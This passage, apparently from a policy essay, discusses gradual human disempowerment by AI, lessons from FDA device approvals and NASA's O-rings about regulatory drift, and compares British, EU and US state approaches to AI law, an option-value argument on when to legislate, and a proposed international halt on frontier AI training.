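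The main objection to these scenarios is that people would respond to what is happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. In their scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements, fight over it and change its course, as they have with earlier technologies. They may even react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

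This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends present trends for decades. But Jedlička does not predict that the opposition will succeed. The social forces the paper lists include attachment to AI and reliance on technologies that have become hard to replace, and both would help the decline continue. Opposition can also come from either side, as when subscribers sued over Amodei's call for a slowdown.

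Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. The history of the O-rings supports them, since NASA's engineers noticed, measured and reported the damage for years. The hip implant is more encouraging because doctors and regulators did correct the mistake, though only after many patients had been harmed.

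Much depends on how fast people lose influence. Suppose they can reverse the loss as long as they still have half the influence they started with, and need ten years to notice, organise and change the law. They have 34 years if their influence falls by 2 per cent a year, which is plenty, but just over three if it falls by 20 per cent a year. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest when the decline is slow. Gradual disempowerment is more plausible if it happens over a few years, in small steps that come close together.

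### Ways to limit drift

One remedy is to compare each step with the original baseline as well as with the previous step. Suppose tests can detect only a fall in safety of 5 per cent or more, and each step lowers safety by 2 per cent. Comparisons with the previous step will never detect the decline, but a comparison with the baseline will detect it at the third step. The EU's code of practice guards against long chains by normally requiring a full assessment of the reference model.

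The original baseline is not always the best one. In 2018, the FDA considered discouraging the use of predicates more than ten years old. Nearly a fifth of clearances then relied on them, according to RAPS. The FDA later dropped the focus on age. An old implant may have decades of evidence supporting it, while old software may lack modern protection against hackers. Comparing a device with everything else in use can also help. The ASR's problems became evident in Australia after nine months, when the registry compared it with all other conventional hips.

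To measure drift in a whole society, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. Governments would need to start soon, because they cannot measure today's baseline later. These figures alone would not show how much human influence is enough.

Another remedy is a budget for total risk. If people will accept at most a 1 per cent risk over fifty steps, each step can have a risk of only about 0.02 per cent. A budget forces developers to decide which steps are worth taking, instead of taking every step that looks acceptable on its own. A single budget has to cover all developers, since five companies that each stayed within 1 per cent would create a total risk of almost 5 per cent.

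Such small risks are hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that a risk is below 0.02 per cent, a developer would need about 15,000 independent trials without a disaster. For AI, the figures in a budget would mostly be expert guesses, and a company close to its limit would be tempted to guess low. A budget is still useful if it makes developers add up their guesses, because the total may be unacceptable even on optimistic figures.

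Regulators can also periodically review the whole system and ask whether they would approve it if it were new. NASA's experience suggests that such reviewers need their own money, their own data and the ability to run their own tests. NASA had an independent outside panel, but it inspected the programme infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious. Reviewers of an AI company are in a similar position if they see only the evidence the company chose to collect.

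Finally, permissions can expire, so that a product has to come off the market unless its makers produce new evidence. The FDA's 2016 order quickly had this effect on metal-on-metal hips once the agency issued it. But ending a permission cannot remove implants already in patients, or recover a model's weights once they are public.

Renewal can also become a formality, even when approvals expire quickly. NASA had to approve the shuttle again before every launch, and it approved the O-rings each time because it had approved them before. To avoid this, regulators would have to judge each renewal by a standard fixed at the start and publicly explain any decision to relax it.

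Companies that rely on existing permissions will probably resist changes to them. When the FDA considered retiring old predicates in 2018, Muoio's *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway* reported that the agency might need help from Congress. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance only recommends choosing predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Even so, the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed have asked the agency to withdraw it, arguing that it is too burdensome and goes beyond the law (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the guidance as "under construction".

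## Should AI law be built piece by piece or as one comprehensive act?

Legislators who write AI law risk repeating the FDA's experience with medical devices, where an early rule turned out badly and the companies that relied on it resisted changes to it. Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, the European Union has passed one large act, and American states have passed a series of narrower laws. We can compare these approaches by asking whether legislators can reverse a bad rule and whether a rule can take effect before the harm occurs.

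### Britain relies on existing regulators

In 2023, the British government published a plan for each industry's regulator to apply five common principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. At first, regulators would have no legal duty to apply them. In *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, Gikay (2024) defends this approach with a theory that starts from Lindblom's. The theory has four parts: separate rules for separate sectors, reliance on existing law, changes based on evidence of actual harm, and rules that officials can adapt quickly.

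Existing law covers some of what an AI law would. For example, British police forces that use facial recognition must assess whether it discriminates, because public bodies have a legal duty to promote equality. Shops that use the same technology have no such duty, but legislators could close that gap without writing a law for all AI.

Facial recognition is also Gikay's main example of why evidence of harm matters. Gikay reports that by the end of 2023, after seven years of use, British police had made no wrongful arrests based on a misidentification, because officers checked the technology's alerts before acting. They avoided such arrests even though an independent review of six trials by London's Metropolitan Police found a success rate of only 19 per cent, which on its own seems a good reason for a ban. Waiting for evidence makes sense for facial recognition because a mistake affects one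 person, who will probably complain, but not when the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

Gikay objects to the EU's AI Act mainly because it lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. Any such list will include some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. The European Commission can amend the list, but only within set limits and perhaps too slowly. Gikay also expected the act itself to be hard to change, because changing it would send an awkward political message. Instead of the list, Gikay would prefer a general principle with a few examples.

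Gikay also thought that Britain's approach needed more law, including a duty on regulators to enforce the principles and a central authority to monitor them. Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee lists ten gaps, including a lack of powers to access models or halt their deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

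The British government has taken some steps towards legislation. In October 2026, it said it would consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cybersecurity bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It then proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

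On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his concern that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it took such a step. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. That access is valuable, since AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

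Reynolds's concern is plausible because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. It also shows the weakness of voluntary testing. If companies might withdraw AISI's access because Britain asked for a legal right to it, they might withdraw it for other reasons too.

Britain's approach is easy to reverse because it contains little law. But more than three years after publishing its plan, the government still could not order a company to stop a dangerous release.

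### The EU amends its act

The EU changed its act sooner than Gikay's argument would suggest. The act came into force in August 2024. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the act. The timetable is now:

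| Part of the act | Applies from | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | A new ban, from December 2026, covers AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | Some systems have until December 2026 to mark their output |
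| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | A delay of 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2028 | A delay of one year, with machinery moved to its own law |

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two delays as the main reasons for changing the high-risk rules. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would check that companies comply. The law adds that experience with the parts already in force can inform the rest, which is an incremental method within a comprehensive act.

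However, the high-risk rules had never applied, so nobody knew from experience whether they prevented harm. The EU had learned only that companies and governments were not ready for them. The delay will be useful if officials finish the standards in that time, but they won't learn from it how well the rules work.

Some of the changes brought the EU closer to Gikay's position. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery law. Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but only to take measures to support this.

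The new ban shows that the EU can also tighten its act, although it did so only after the harm had become widespread. Legislators added the ban after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

Evidence was only one of the reasons for the amendments. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recounts warnings from civil society groups that changing the act under American pressure could undermine protections they had fought for. If legislators can easily revise an act in response to evidence, companies and foreign governments can also weaken it more easily.

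The EU's comprehensive act applied to frontier models before the piecemeal laws did. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, five months before California's law did but more than four years after the Commission proposed the act in 2021.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American states have come closest to making AI law in small steps. California's legislature first passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base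 model.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is less demanding. It requires frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks, which many of them already did voluntarily. It also protects employees who report such risks, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on transparency. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, then added annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

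Later states built on the text of earlier laws, starting with California's, but had very little time to see how those laws worked in practice. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's law had taken effect. When Illinois acted, California's law had applied for about half a year and New York's had not yet taken effect.

Winter and Bullock recommend starting with disclosure rules and adding audits once those are in place, so that outsiders can check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. This order is still sensible, because an auditor can do more if the company has already had to write down its plan.

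But the audits may come late. The first year of audits begins about 18 months after the signing of the Illinois law. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.5 months, as METR found among models released in 2025, it will grow about 35-fold in that time.

In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock argue that the measure would have been very hard to reverse, because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023). A ban on regulation can therefore be at least as hard to reverse as the regulations it prevents.

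### The option argument for not legislating yet

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option theory to argue against passing AI bills too soon. A government that regulates now commits itself to rules that may be wrong, while one that waits can see where problems arise and still act later. Arrow and Fisher treated developing wild land as the irreversible choice, whereas Rinehart argues that the law is hard to undo. Both arguments can apply at once, so we need to compare the danger of being stuck with a bad law with that of being stuck with a harmful technology.

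Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will do 100 units of harm unless a strict law prevents it. Passing the law now would be certain to prevent the harm, but society would lose 15 units of benefits even if the law turned out to be unnecessary.

If the government waits to find out whether the law is necessary and can always pass it in time, it will pay 15 only when the danger is real, or 3 on average. If it can never pass the law in time, it will lose 20 on average. If the chance of acting in time is *q*, the average loss from waiting is

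0.2 × [15*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 20 − 17*q*.

Waiting is better than legislating now if *q* is above about 29 per cent.

Now suppose legislators would repeal an unnecessary law early enough to reduce its cost from 15 to 5. Passing it now would then cost only 7 on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15), and waiting would be better only if *q* were above about 76 per cent. The required chance of acting in time is higher still if the possible harm is larger:

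| | Possible harm of 100 | Possible harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators never repeal the law | 29% | 99.4% |
| Legislators repeal it if it is unnecessary | 76% | 99.8% |

The argument for waiting is strongest when a bad law would be permanent, the possible harm is moderate and the government can act quickly. Rinehart gives some reasons to think the American government could act. It has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and it can already use consumer protection law and order product recalls. These powers are better suited to faulty products than to a model that someone has already copied or that is dangerous before its release.

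Rinehart also thinks detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them. But laws such as SB 53 mainly help detect such risks, so the option argument counts much less against them than against strict limits. Detection also has to come early enough for someone to respond.

Experience since 2024 supports both sides. DeepSeek's model showed how quickly a legal definition can become outdated, as Rinehart would expect. But Winter and Bullock point out that it would probably have been legal to give the public, without warning, a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. The public depended on Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back.

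*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly for restraint, saying that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. One of its concerns is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. That risk is a reason to be careful about what a law says and who enforces it, but a badly designed law carries the risk whether legislators pass it early or late.

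### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agree that governments should avoid overregulating AI now. But they think governments cannot regulate competently at short notice, because recruiting experts, setting up secure tests and designing legal powers take years. Their strategy, radical optionality, is to build this capacity immediately so that governments can impose restrictions later if necessary.

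In the example above, this means raising *q*. If preparation increases the chance of acting in time from 30 to 80 per cent, the average loss from waiting falls from 14.9 to 6.4, so preparation is worth up to 8.5 units. Because the stakes are so high, Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They would accept a measure that had only a 5 per cent chance of helping.

Most of the measures they propose would cost companies little. These include reports to government, public disclosure, whistleblower protection, testing, better security for model weights, and higher pay for government experts. They also suggest legal guidance so companies can share safety information without breaking antitrust law, the issue in the subscribers' lawsuit.

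To keep rules from becoming outdated, Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models count as frontier models, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Legislators could also write some restrictions as if-then rules, like the commitments in company frameworks. The drawback is that unelected officials would gain power, so Winter and Bullock want elected politicians to oversee those officials closely.

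One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract negotiation.

Their measures may be too easy to reverse. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers report safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A government can therefore lose its capacity to regulate long before it needs to use that capacity.

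Giving a government powers also doesn't guarantee that it will decide to use them. A commenter on a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026) points out that the harder problem is deciding when to use them. The evidence may be as ambiguous for a government as it was for Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause.

Britain has built part of what Winter and Bullock recommend. AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but the government has no power to halt a release if AISI finds a serious danger. The clause the government proposed in October would help with access and testing, and would be less rigid than the duty Reynolds rejected because ministers could choose when to use it.

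### Rules that expect to change

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regulating early but planning to review periodically how the rules have worked and to update them as regulators learn more. It draws on earlier work by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and treats regulation as a kind of technology, with benefits and risks of its own.

The paper argues that this should be the normal approach to new technologies because people know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. The EU's act already has some features of this approach. For example, it requires regular review of its list of banned uses, and the new ban shows that legislators can extend the list.

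Periodic reviews may come too late for extreme risks, so the paper treats these separately. Regulators should first specify the extreme outcomes, both good and bad, and then use scenarios to plan for them before any occurs. This would help a government recognise a danger sooner and prepare a response. But scenarios alone don't restrain anyone, so the government would still have to decide how much evidence to require before acting.

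People may also react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it. The paper recommends preparing to cope with these risks as well as trying to prevent them. AI developers might move training to a country with weaker rules, so a government would also need defences against models it could not regulate. Such preparation is sensible for cyberattacks, which defenders can survive and learn from, but it would not help against a harm that leaves nobody able to respond.

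### Starting with an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to begin with a very large measure. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until developers can proceed safely, potentially for decades. People could keep using current, safe AI applications.

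The agreement would limit new training by the total number of calculations involved:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

The agreement's upper limit on training would be lower than the amount of computation developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

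A fixed limit would still become weaker as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, a training run four years later would achieve what had once taken 81 times as many calculations. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research.

The coalition would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how people use them. Anyone with chips in one place equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers.

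They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these costs. The example above supports their argument if the danger is that large, because a government facing a possible loss of 10,000 could wait only if it was almost certain to act in time. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or pandemic, and that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. The second objection is weaker against a plan that requires China to take part.

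Governments could reverse a halt more easily than they could reverse the creation of a superintelligence. The coalition could change the limits, and Scher and colleagues would have few decision-makers partly to make this easier. But nobody could recover the benefits lost during the halt, such as lives a new medicine would have saved. Governments would also find it hard to know when to end the halt if Yudkowsky and Soares, from the same institute as Scher and colleagues, are right that no safe test can show how a superintelligence would behave.

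The bigger problem is whether governments will adopt the agreement in time. Scher and colleagues think it would work if adopted today, but concede that the political will does not exist. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of such a treaty in the near future. Every delay also makes the agreement harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and better algorithms need fewer of them.

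Scher and colleagues therefore also describe introducing the full agreement gradually, in stages. Some parts of it suit this well. For example, governments could start counting chips before they agreed on any limits, and would learn whether they could trust each other's figures.

The halt itself is harder to introduce in stages because, like Schulman's Moon programme, it needs a minimum scale to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Each stage would therefore have to lead to the next before a competitor caught up.
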